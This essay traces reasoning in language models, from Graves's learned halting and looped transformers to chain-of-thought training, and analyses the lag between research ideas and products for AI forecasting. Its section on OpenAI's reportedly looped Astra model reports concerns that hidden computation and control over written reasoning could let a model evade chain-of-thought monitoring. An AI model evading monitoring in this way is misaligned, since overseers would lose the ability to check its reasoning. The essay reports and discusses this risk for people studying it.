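The text a model is trained on before reinforcement learning can matter a great deal. In Meta's *Thinking Mid-training*, researchers put Llama-3-8B through an extra stage of training on text with reasoning added. Its average accuracy on five tests was then 3.2 times as high as when they applied reinforcement learning directly. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* similarly reports that adding scientific material in an intermediate stage raised scores on hard science questions by 17 to 28 points, while adding it during reinforcement learning barely changed overall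 reasoning.

### The recipe on a model from 2020 or 2022

The recipe partly worked in 2022, when DeepMind's version of STaR's loop clearly improved a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. But it did not produce the long, self-correcting chains of thought that made o1 and R1 notable.

One likely reason is that models at the time solved too few hard problems. R1-Zero scored 15.6 percent on the AIME at the start of training, and it wrote 16 answers to each question during training. If all the problems were equally hard, 93 percent of these groups would include a right answer to learn from. For a model that started at 1 percent, only 15 percent of the groups would. Easier problems would have given older models more to learn from, but as GSM8K showed, easy problems don't require long chains. GPT-3 also had room for only 2,048 tokens, including the question, while R1-Zero's responses grew to several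 times that length.

The experiments on Qwen and Llama can't settle whether training adds reasoning or brings out what pretraining gave, because recent base models don't represent older ones well. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* notes that most leading models now go through an intermediate training stage on specialized data such as math, code and instructions. Recent base models may also have been trained on chains of thought written by other models, a kind of text that hardly existed in 2020.

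Pratyush Maini looked for traces of such text in *Reverse Engineering a Phase Change in GPT's Training Data* (2025). He used a test about the seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist, to investigate why models that are not sold as reasoning models have started "thinking out loud". The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* describes the work as measuring the rise of reasoning data in OpenAI's models between June 2023 and August 2025. The evidence is indirect, since OpenAI doesn't publish its training data and a model could also pick up the habit after pretraining. But if Maini is right, we can't infer what GPT-3 would have done from even an ordinary 2025 model.

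Reasoning text from other models helps but is apparently not necessary. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch without using outside models as teachers, and the model scored 97.0 percent on the 2025 AIME. According to a conference talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Microsoft also filtered text by other language models out of its web data. However, ordinary web text made up only 15 percent of the training mix, compared with roughly 85 percent for GPT-3, so the training still differed from that of a 2020 model.

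Running DeepSeek's training on an old model would test this directly. BLOOM, a public model from 2022, is about the size of GPT-3 and would be a better stand-in for it than any Qwen model. Until someone does this, it seems most plausible that GPT-3 would have improved somewhat on school problems and very little on olympiad problems, and that better base models account for a good part of the progress between 2022 and 2024.

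That still isn't a good reason to date the origin of reasoning to pretraining. Pretraining also gave these models their ability to translate, summarize and write code, so it would equally be the origin of those abilities. It explains when training on a model's own reasoning could start to help, but not where the idea came from.

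## Hidden computation from 2018 to recurrent depth in 2026

Scratchpads, prompts and reinforcement learning all gave language models more computation by having them write more text. A smaller group of researchers stayed closer to what Graves built in 2016, a network that repeats its own computation without writing anything. If a major product now works this way, Graves's approach has a different deployment date from o1's.

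### The same layer again

An ordinary transformer sends each token once through a stack of layers with different weights. In *Universal Transformers* (2018), Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues applied a single layer repeatedly, so the network could become deeper without gaining parameters. They also gave each position in the text its own version of Graves's halting unit. As Sebastian Raschka explains in a September 2026 review of such designs, this lets positions stop after different numbers of steps, up to a fixed maximum. A position that has stopped keeps its state while the others continue.

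The network took more steps on harder questions. On bAbI, a set of very short stories with questions, it averaged 2.3 steps per position when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. It learned all 20 types of question, while an ordinary transformer failed on 12. The network also beat an ordinary transformer by 0.9 BLEU points at translating English into German, but Dehghani and colleagues left out the halting unit for that experiment. So the gain in translation came from repetition alone, much as Fojo and colleagues had found on parity and addition.

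Google soon released ALBERT (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a version of BERT that runs the same layer 12 times and has no halting mechanism. Reusing the layer saved a lot of memory but slightly reduced accuracy.

*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021), from DeepMind, changed the halting rule itself. At each step n the network outputs λ_n, the probability of stopping there if it has got that far. The overall probability of stopping at step n is then

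p_n = λ_n · (1 − λ_1) · … · (1 − λ_{n−1})

With values of 0.4, 0.5 and 1, the network stops after one step 40 percent of the time, and after two or three steps 30 percent of the time each. Graves used his halting probabilities to average the outputs. PonderNet averages the errors instead, and training minimizes

Σ_n p_n · L_n + β · KL(p ‖ g)

Here L_n is the error of the answer at step n. The second term measures how much the stopping probabilities differ from g, a distribution whose average number of steps the researchers choose, and β is the weight on that term. If the three answers have errors of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the first term is 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.58.

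Since the errors count separately, each answer has to be good by itself, and blending several half-right answers no longer helps. The network can stop at random when in use, but training never draws a random number, which avoids the noise that made Graves reject random stopping. A target number of steps is also easier to choose than Graves's time penalty.

Banino and colleagues trained PonderNet and Graves's method on parity problems with up to 48 numbers and tested them on problems with 49 to 96. PonderNet got almost everything right, while Graves's method did no better than guessing. This is a good result for learned halting on a task Graves had chosen, but it doesn't show whether a well-chosen fixed number of steps would have done as well.

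### Pauses and unwritten thoughts

Two later methods added hidden computation to language models without repeating layers within a forward pass. In *Think Before You Speak* (2023), Goyal, Ji and colleagues put copies of a special pause token after the question and ignored the model's outputs until the last pause token. Each pause token lets the network do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen the chain of sequential steps, because the top layer's output isn't fed back into the bottom layer.

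Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots did not improve their model's answers, but the model had never been trained with dots. Goyal and colleagues included pause tokens in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and a model with 1 billion parameters then improved on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 points on a reading test but only 1 point on GSM8K. Adding pauses only during fine-tuning gave mixed results. Lack of training may therefore explain part of the failure with dots, but pauses also seem to be a poor substitute for written steps in mathematics.

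*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Coconut. Instead of picking a token after each forward pass, Coconut feeds the final hidden state, a list of numbers, back into the model as the next input. The model produces several of these "continuous thoughts" and then answers in words.

Hao and colleagues started with GPT-2 and written chains of thought. They replaced the first written step with hidden states, then the first two, and so on until few or no words were left. This let gradients flow back through the thoughts, as they had in Graves's networks. The results depended on the task:

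| Method | GSM8K | Logic puzzles (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |

Coconut did much better than written steps on puzzles that require searching through many connections, perhaps because a hidden state can represent several possibilities at once while a written step follows only one. On GSM8K it scored about 9 points lower than written steps but used a third as many tokens. Without the gradual replacement of written steps during training, its GSM8K score was 14.4 percent, lower than with no steps. This kind of hidden reasoning therefore required training on written reasoning first, and it draws at least as much on chain-of-thought prompting as on Graves's work.

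*Full-bandwidth transformer*, a paper from August 2026, keeps the written token but adds the previous final state to it. According to Raschka, this shortened the written reasoning of a 1-billion-parameter model without lowering its accuracy, but the reasoning was no longer shorter after the model was trained to follow instructions.

### Four layers, 32 times

The model closest to what OpenAI reportedly built comes from Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). It has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers, in three groups. The first two layers, the prelude, turn the text into an internal representation. The next four, the core, run repeatedly. The last two, the coda, turn the result into a prediction of the next token. If x is the text and r the number of loops, then

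e = P(x)

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}) for i = 1, …, r

output = C(s_r)

where P, R and C are the prelude, core and coda. The starting state s_0 is random. The core receives e again on every loop, so it can't lose track of the question however long it runs.

With r loops, a token passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, which is 8 layers for one loop, 132 for 32 loops and 260 for 64 loops. The core has about 1.5 billion of the model's parameters, so 32 loops take roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters, but the weights take up far less memory.

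Geiping and colleagues trained the model on 800 billion tokens. They chose the number of loops at random for each training step, with an average of 32 and occasionally many more. Varying the number pushes the model to improve its state gradually and to do no harm if it keeps looping, whereas a network that always ran 32 loops might learn a routine that works only after exactly 32. To save memory, they propagated gradients back through only the last eight loops. Unlike Coconut, the model needed no special examples of reasoning, because it trained on ordinary pretraining data.

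More loops raised accuracy by an amount that depended on the task:

| Test | 1 loop | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 29% | 65% |
| Easy science questions (ARC) | 35% | 70% |
| GSM8K, with written steps | 0% | 35 to 42%, depending on the scoring |

Accuracy on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25 percent, levels off after about eight loops, as Raschka notes, while scores on GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval improve with more. This fits the idea that calculations need more steps than easy predictions. The model also wrote out its steps on GSM8K, so the loops there added to the chain of thought rather than replacing it.

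The one-loop column exaggerates the benefit of looping, since the model was rarely trained to stop that early. Geiping and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical model without loops. After 180 billion tokens, it scored about 2 percent on GSM8K, while the looped version scored about 10 percent with 32 loops but used many times more computation per token. The finished model performed about as well as the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo, an ordinary open model trained on about three times as much text. Repeating a layer clearly helps, but probably much less than adding a new one.

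Whoever runs the model can fix the number of loops or let it vary by token. If it varies, the program compares the predictions after successive loops and stops when they barely differ. The model needs no special training for this, whereas Graves's halting unit had to be trained. On one broad exam, the model took about 3.5 more loops for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics.

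### Small models that solve puzzles

Learned halting returned in 2025 in networks that are tiny by current standards and don't write text. The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 27 million parameters and repeatedly revises a whole solution, such as a completed Sudoku grid. A part trained by reinforcement learning estimates whether stopping or continuing is more likely to lead to a correct solution, which the paper calls adaptive computation time. After training on about 1,000 examples, the model solved 55 percent of a set of very hard Sudokus. It also scored 40 percent on public puzzles from ARC Prize's first test, but only 32 percent when ARC Prize tested it on hidden ones.

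Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified this design in *Less is More* (2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model has two layers and about 7 million parameters, and a version of it solved 87 percent of the same Sudokus. Its halting unit only learns to predict whether the current solution is correct. This saves time during training because the network moves on from a puzzle once it has solved it. After training, the network runs all 16 rounds of revision on every puzzle because that gives the best results.

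### Fewer loops in bigger models

The looped language models that followed Geiping's are more practical and repeat much less:

| Model | Layers repeated | Loops | Learned halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping's model, 2025 | 4 of 8 | 32 on average in training | No |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B (ByteDance), 2025 | All 48 | 4 | Yes, but see below |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B, July 2026 | All 22 | 2 | No |
| SMELT, September 2026 | The middle half | 2 | No |

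Ouro has a learned exit gate similar to those of Graves and PonderNet. But the published program runs all four loops before choosing an output, so the gate saves no computation. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop improved the model too little to justify the extra computation, and that more loops made training less stable.

*Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) came closer to Graves's goal. In one version, a small router assigns each token one, two or three loops in advance, based on the token and its context. An ordinary transformer did better at the smallest size tested. Larger models with the router caught up and often did better for the same training computation, though their lead was small after long training.

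Looping layers saves memory for weights, but not computation. Running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once. SMELT therefore adjusted its looped models to match ordinary ones in computation per token, number of parameters and memory for earlier text. It estimated that looping still reduced the training computation needed to reach a given prediction error by 7 to 18 percent.

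*Beyond Parameters* (2025) found that repeating layers hardly changed how much information a model could store but improved its multi-step mathematics. This suggests that such a gain comes from the extra steps of computation, whereas storing more knowledge requires more weights. The results of Geiping's model on HellaSwag and GSM8K are consistent with this.

### Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, used recurrent depth. TechCrunch followed the next day with reactions from safety researchers, which Slashdot quoted in *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Astra reportedly made limited use of the technique, but Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organization Redwood Research, feared that OpenAI could later massively increase the repetition.

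OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI limited access to certain organizations at first and said it would extend access to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. ChatGPT Plus subscribers got it that Friday, according to Tech Brew.

OpenAI has not clearly confirmed the design. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That rules out running most of the network dozens of times, but allows a few loops or none. For example, a network with 60 layers that runs half of them three times is as deep as one with 120 different layers.

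Accounts of OpenAI's position differ. In a Fortune article on safety experts' worries about Astra's design, Kahn (2026) reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, which would amount to confirming that it uses looping. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes The Information's story, without specifying which part. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some looping but stresses that this is unconfirmed. Three months later, on 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

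Astra's test results fit the report but can't confirm it. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimates how hard a math problem a model can solve in a single forward pass, without written steps. It measures difficulty by how long the problem would take a person. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Looping could explain the increase, but so could better pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) credits both lower perplexity and "some architectural changes" with improving reasoning without written steps.

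OpenAI discusses architecture in one place in the system card. Astra is much better than Sol at following instructions about what its chain of thought should look like, and OpenAI is "quite confident" that no architectural change is specifically responsible. That statement is about control over written reasoning, so it doesn't establish whether Astra uses looping. Gizmodo reports a similar remark by Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, who attributed the decline in monitorability to models becoming more intelligent.

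Computation that leaves no text is harder for people to check. In OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute concludes that Astra's much greater ability to reason within a single forward pass, together with its control over its chain of thought, could let it evade monitoring. The institute did not directly test whether Astra succeeds.

If Astra uses looping, most of its ability probably still comes from elsewhere. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power, but the SMELT comparison, which controlled for more, found a far smaller reduction. Astra also writes chains of thought, which it learned to do through reinforcement learning, as o1 did. So at most, OpenAI added recurrent depth to an existing kind of reasoning model.

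### Descendant or look-alike?

Citations connect Graves to the published looped models. Dehghani and colleagues took the halting unit in Universal Transformers directly from Graves, and Geiping and colleagues cite that paper as the work that brought recurrence to transformers. But Geiping's group drew on research by Schwarzschild, Bansal and others for feeding the input back in and varying the number of loops. Starting in 2021, those researchers trained small networks to solve larger mazes by running longer.

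Astra has no such citation trail because OpenAI has not published a description of its architecture. The Information reportedly likened its method to Geiping's, which would place Astra three steps from Graves, but a resemblance noticed by reporters is weak evidence that one method was derived from the other. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote *Universal Transformers* and later helped lead the work on o1, is a plausible link between the earlier research and Astra, but nothing public connects him to this part of Astra's design.

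Repeated computation with the same weights is older than Graves's paper, since every recurrent network does it. Graves contributed a rule for learning when to stop, and no report attributes such a rule to Astra. If OpenAI built Astra to loop a fixed number of times, the model has the repeated computation that produced most of the benefit in later tests of Graves's networks, but lacks the learned stopping rule that was new in 2016.

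If The Information's report is correct and the idea being dated is repetition, the lag from March 2016 to Astra's release is ten years and five months. The lag would be about the same if the report were wrong, because Nanbeige's looped model came out in July 2026, though far fewer people use it. The lag depends much more on what counts as deployment, since counting ALBERT, which was publicly available by the end of 2019, would cut it to less than four years. There is still no confirmed deployment date for a widely used language model that learns how long to compute without writing anything down.

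## How the start date changes the measured lag

Written reasoning has firmer dates than hidden computation, so its lag is easy to calculate after choosing a start and an end. In the table, the start date for each paper is the day it first appeared online. For the GPT-3 users, it is 17 July 2020, the day of the earliest posts whose exact date is known. All lags are in years.

| Start | Date | To ChatGPT (30 Nov 2022) | To o1-preview (12 Sept 2024) | To R1 (20 Jan 2025) | To GPT-5 (7 Aug 2025) |
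|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graves's learned halting | 29 March 2016 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| Ling's written solutions | 11 May 2017 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.2 |
| GPT-3 users | 17 July 2020 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| GSM8K and verifiers | 27 October 2021 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Scratchpads | 30 November 2021 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 28 January 2022 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
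| STaR | 28 March 2022 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

About 70 percent of the spread in measured lags comes from the choice of start date. The lags range from 0.7 to 9.4 years, a spread of 8.7 years. Moving the start from Graves to STaR shortens the lag by 6.0 years, and moving the end from ChatGPT to GPT-5 lengthens it by 2.7. Without ChatGPT, which was not a reasoning model, the start date's share is nearly 90 percent, because the other three products came out within 11 months of each other.

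For people who already agree on a start in 2021 or 2022, the choice of end date matters more than the choice of start date, because the last four starts in the table all fall within five months. The lag to GPT-5 is five times the lag to ChatGPT when counted from STaR, but only 40 percent longer when counted from Graves.

### What counts as deployment

ChatGPT is the earliest defensible end point. It was the first language model with a mass audience, and it often wrote out its working on math problems without being asked, though this is a common impression of the early ChatGPT rather than a measured rate. People also started using it quickly. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that language model use in consumer complaints and corporate press releases surged three to four months after ChatGPT's release.

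ChatGPT put written steps into use, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI had trained it to reason using its own graded solutions, as in STaR. Its release can therefore end a lag that starts with people getting a model to write its steps, such as the ten months from Wei's paper or the 2.4 years from the GPT-3 users. The 0.7 years from STaR to ChatGPT doesn't measure how long STaR's idea took to reach a product, because as far as anyone knows ChatGPT didn't use it.

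The release of o1-preview is the obvious end point for trained reasoning, though at first only paying customers could use it. That date may also be too late, because if the Q* project of November 2023 was an early version of o1, the method was working inside OpenAI about 20 months after STaR.

DeepSeek-R1 is a better choice if an idea counts as deployed once other developers can use it, since DeepSeek published both the model and the method. Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil estimates that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on R1's reinforcement learning, while leading companies often spent tens of millions pretraining a single model. A lack of money for reinforcement learning therefore can't explain much of the wait.

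GPT-5 is the latest of the four. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a single system, available to all users, that selects between a quick response and longer thinking. Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive* instead describes a combination of models, with easy questions going to the faster ones. Platformer expected GPT-5 to give tens of millions of people their first contact with OpenAI's reasoning models.

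OpenAI had let free users try a small reasoning model, o3-mini, since January, although Fortune (2025) reported that they had never had access to one before GPT-5. Few of them used it. Shortly after GPT-5 launched, Altman said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to only 7 percent, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7 to 24 percent (quoted in Willison 2025). Before the launch, then, most people had probably been getting answers without trained reasoning because they never changed the default setting.

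The lag from Graves's 2016 paper is 9.4 years if it ends at GPT-5 and 8.5 years if it ends at o1-preview. Graves wanted a system that learns how much computation each input needs, so GPT-5 is arguably the right end point. But o1-preview already wrote longer chains of thought for harder questions, which makes it just as easy to defend.

### A general aim or a nearly finished recipe

The 8.5 years from Graves to o1-preview cover two quite different periods, the six years from Graves to STaR and the two and a half from STaR to o1-preview.

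In 2016 Graves had an aim and a mechanism that worked on small problems. The transformer didn't exist yet, nor did general pretrained language models or the practice of getting them to write out their steps. Researchers spent most of the next six years inventing these things, usually while working on other problems such as translation. Taking Graves's paper more seriously would not have shortened this period much.

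By March 2022, Zelikman and colleagues had a procedure that contained all five parts of trained reasoning. The remaining work was to find better base models and harder problems, improve the algorithm, and pay for a large training run. A company that believed in the method could have started immediately, and perhaps OpenAI did.

The long figure, eight and a half years, therefore measures the time from a general aim to a product, and the short one, two and a half years, measures the time from a nearly complete recipe to a product. Which one is more useful for a forecast depends on how developed the idea is. For example, if a promising paper about models that keep learning after training has shown a small effect on an artificial task, expecting a product in two and a half years would be very optimistic. If its method improves a general language model and mainly needs a larger one, eight and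 a half years is probably too long.

Readers often find it hard to tell which kind of paper they are reading. STaR scored far below OpenAI's verifiers on GSM8K, and hardly anyone in 2022 could have known that STaR was closer to the way reasoning models were eventually trained.

### Adding the lag to the wait

These lags matter most to people who forecast transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some of them doubt that language models can get that far and think a new idea is necessary. In that case

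arrival date = today + wait for the idea + lag from the idea to its use

The choice of lag can change a forecast from a few years to almost two decades. If someone published the missing idea today, in December 2026, it would come into use in mid-2029 with a lag of 2.5 years, in mid-2035 with a lag of 8.5 years, and around the start of 2045 with a lag of 18 years. If the idea is still five years away, each date is five years later.

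In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave reasons to expect long lags. He thinks people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes: research, hype, deployment at scale, and change to the whole economy. New research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and some take much longer. A gold rush often follows, in which major tweaks to essentially the same idea appear about every six months.

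Brooks's ten to twenty years ends at a laboratory demonstration, so measuring to o1-preview, a product, already favors him. DeepMind's experiments of late 2022, which clearly improved a large model by training it on its own solutions, came less than seven years after Graves's 2016 paper and less than one year after STaR. The research phase reaches ten years only if it starts with Schmidhuber's self-delimiting networks of 2012.

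The lag in Brooks's main example also depends on the start date. He describes today's language models as sixty years in the making, which fits a start in 1960, when researchers settled on the type of artificial neuron that networks still use. But he also mentions the first mathematical neurons, from 1943, and starting there would make the lag nearly eighty years. Starting in 2012, when deep networks succeeded at labeling images, would make it ten.

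He could reply that reasoning models were never a new research idea in his sense, just one of the tweaks made during the gold rush over language models. This reply seems fairly strong to me, and Epoch AI similarly sees reasoning models as continuous with earlier innovations. But if they were a tweak, neither side can use their lag as evidence of how long a really new idea would take.

For software, Brooks allows another 20 years or more between a well-engineered product and mass adoption. Bell Labs began developing Unix in 1969, and Linux, a free Unix-like system, dates from 1991, but Microsoft didn't adopt Linux until 2012. In another post, *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he says one of his own contributions, now important for drones and mobile robots, took thirty years to start becoming practical.

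Reasoning models mostly skipped this stage because ChatGPT already had users, and OpenAI only had to change the model behind it. Another new idea could skip it too if it arrives as an update to an existing chatbot, but not if it needs new machines, such as self-driving cars. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway in 1987, and the market leader, Waymo, now has a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

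His last clock, for reshaping the world's economy, runs for more than 50 years of deployment at scale. If he is right, a difference of a few years in the start date hardly matters for transformative AI. But his examples, such as electrification and container shipping, required people to build a great deal of physical equipment. People who expect faster change generally expect AI to do much of its own deployment, which none of those technologies could do.

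### Eighteen years from the algorithm, three from the data

A much-quoted figure for AI comes from Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), a short essay by the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross. He took six of the most publicized advances of the previous decades and asked how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time:

| Advance | Main algorithm | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
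|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue's chess victory, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 years | Same year |
| Watson's Jeopardy! victory, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet's object recognition, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 years | 4 years |
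| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 years | 2 years |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the datasets less than 3. Wissner-Gross suggested that a shortage of good data might have held AI back more than a shortage of algorithms.

The average lag of 18 years looks less like a fixed interval when one considers the algorithms' dates. All six algorithms appeared between 1983 and 1992, while the advances run from 1994 to 2015, so the lag grows with almost every advance, from 10 years to more than 20. The average mostly reflects Wissner-Gross's tracing of every advance to work from about the same decade.

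He also dated each method from its ancestor rather than from the version people used. DeepMind's Atari player used a variant of Q-learning that included a deep network, which DeepMind first published in 2013. Counting from that year, the lag is two years instead of 23.

The same choice arises with reasoning models. Policy gradient methods go back at least to 1992, which would give o1-preview a lag of 32 years. GRPO, the version DeepSeek used for R1, was less than a year old when R1 came out. The GSM8K dataset preceded o1-preview by 2.9 years, close to Wissner-Gross's average, though o1 surely needed much harder problems than GSM8K contains.

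Wissner-Gross drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the one that would support long timelines. He guessed that the key algorithms have often already been published and lack only suitable data. If so, most of the 18 years have passed before anybody notices the idea, and there is no reason to add them to a forecast. He thought existing algorithms might be enough for machines to pass standardized exams within a few years, given the right data. Machines do pass them now, but they use the transformer, which researchers published the year after his essay. So he was probably right about the importance of data, but his claim about the algorithms remains unproven.

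### Have lags become shorter?

The blogger Scott Alexander replies directly to people who take comfort in the need for a new idea. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he starts with the wait. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted a years will last more than another t years with probability

a / (a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance that the next idea of that size arrives within nine years. The chance that it takes more than three years is 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent chance that it arrives sooner. For an idea as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25 percent chance of arrival within about five years. Skeptics who want a new paradigm should therefore take early dates seriously.

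Alexander's three-year estimate from Lindy's Law covers only the wait for a new paradigm, so the lag has to be added to it. A 2.5-year lag makes the total 5.5 years, and an 8.5-year lag makes it 11.5. Alexander argues that the lag will be short because the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into building larger models, which companies have already done. A laboratory willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly give it as much computing power as it needed.

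The history of reasoning models partly supports this. A good part of the years after 2022 was probably spent waiting for better base models, and that wait won't be needed for an idea that can start from today's models. But some of the lag remained even with large models. Google announced PaLM within a month of STaR, and OpenAI released GPT-4 eighteen months before o1-preview. Something other than size also took time, whether the algorithm, the practice problems or the decision to try.

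Alexander's list of landmark discoveries dates the transformer to 2017, the year of the paper, but chain of thought and test-time compute to 2024, the year of the product. Because the list uses the product's release as the start date for reasoning models, their measured lag is zero.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects an even shorter lag. He thinks the next paradigm will resemble the human brain's learning algorithm, and he gives it at most two years from when it starts to look relevant at all to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. He points out that it took five years to get from no large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks even this overstates the time a new paradigm would need, because people had to build huge data centers and train a generation of experts during those years.

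Byrnes thinks superintelligence is probably still 5 to 25 years away, because most of the work comes before the idea looks relevant. He starts measuring the lag very late, which is much of the reason it is so short. A commenter on the essay objects that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick results. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but developing them still took years of research. STaR's loop, for example, fits into five steps, but the first famous product came two and a half years later.

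The best evidence that research itself has sped up comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their risks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data about models, computing and staff. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That earlier period includes the release of o1-preview, so the lags in the table come largely from the slower era.

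Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. The estimated acceleration depends on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

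If everything between STaR and o1-preview had gone twice as fast, the lag would have been 15 months instead of 30. If only half of the work had sped up, it would have been about 22 months. METR studied how fast models improve, mostly on tasks with clear answers, and didn't measure this lag directly. An idea can go unused for years while models improve by other means. Still, faster research should shorten the wait for better base models and probably makes old ideas easier to try. It could also shorten the search for new ideas, in which case both terms in the forecast would shrink.

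### What one case can tell a forecaster

If someone had said at the end of 2021, correctly, that language models needed a new approach before they could solve olympiad problems, adding Brooks's lower figure of ten years would have put success at the end of 2031, and adding Wissner-Gross's 18 years would have put it at the end of 2039. o1-preview came out less than three years after the end of 2021. The short lag of 2.5 years also gives a large error when counted from an earlier start. A reader of Graves's paper who added it in March 2016 would have expected a product in September 2018, six years too early.

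Reasoning in language models is only one idea, and people study it because it worked. Measuring only successful ideas makes lags look too short. A fair estimate would start with a list of promising ideas from, say, 2016 and follow all of them. Suppose there were five, and two reached products after three and eight years while the other three are still unused after ten. The average lag for the two successes is 5.5 years, but the median for all five is more than ten, by an unknown amount.

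The lag from Graves's paper is 8.5 years if one counts its aim, but at least 10.7 years and still growing if one counts its mechanism, learned halting.

Searching for an idea's precursors has the opposite effect. Once the idea has succeeded, people find older and older papers that resemble it, and each one lengthens the measured lag. The choice of window similarly affected the results of Project Hindsight and TRACES, and perhaps the 17-year figure in medicine. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), which counts how often the largest language models adopted particular innovations, including chain of thought, calls its choices of innovations and their origins "somewhat arbitrary". Nobody knows the size of either bias, so we can't assume they cancel out.

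Future lags may be even harder to measure. The candidate start dates for reasoning are public because researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere published their work. If a company keeps the next idea secret until the product is ready, outsiders will measure a lag of zero.

The most serious problem with the forecasting argument is that the needed idea may already have been published. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, thinks large language models are the wrong route to human-level AI, and he proposed an alternative in a June 2022 paper. If he is right and his idea takes 8.5 years to succeed, it should do so around the end of 2030, and counting 8.5 years from today would give too late a date. If such ideas take 2.5 years, his should have succeeded by the end of 2024, and the fact that it hasn't is some evidence that it doesn't work or isn't finished. Alexander similarly expects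 that if progress with language models stalled, companies would spend a few months trying proposals they already have.

A longer lag doesn't necessarily mean a longer wait for the next breakthrough. Suppose researchers publish a big enough idea once every six years on average, at random times, and each idea takes 8.5 years to reach a product. The resulting products also arrive once every six years on average, because the lag postpones all of them equally. Someone who doesn't know which ideas are already on their way should expect to wait six years for the next product, whether the lag is 8.5 years or 2.5. The longer lag only raises the average number of ideas that are published but not yet in use, from about 0.4 to 1.4.

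A forecast should use the full lag only if there is good reason to think that nobody has published the idea yet, which is hard to know. In December 2021, a skeptic could easily have believed that nobody had published the idea for reasoning, even though Nye and colleagues had proposed combining scratchpads with reinforcement learning a few days earlier.
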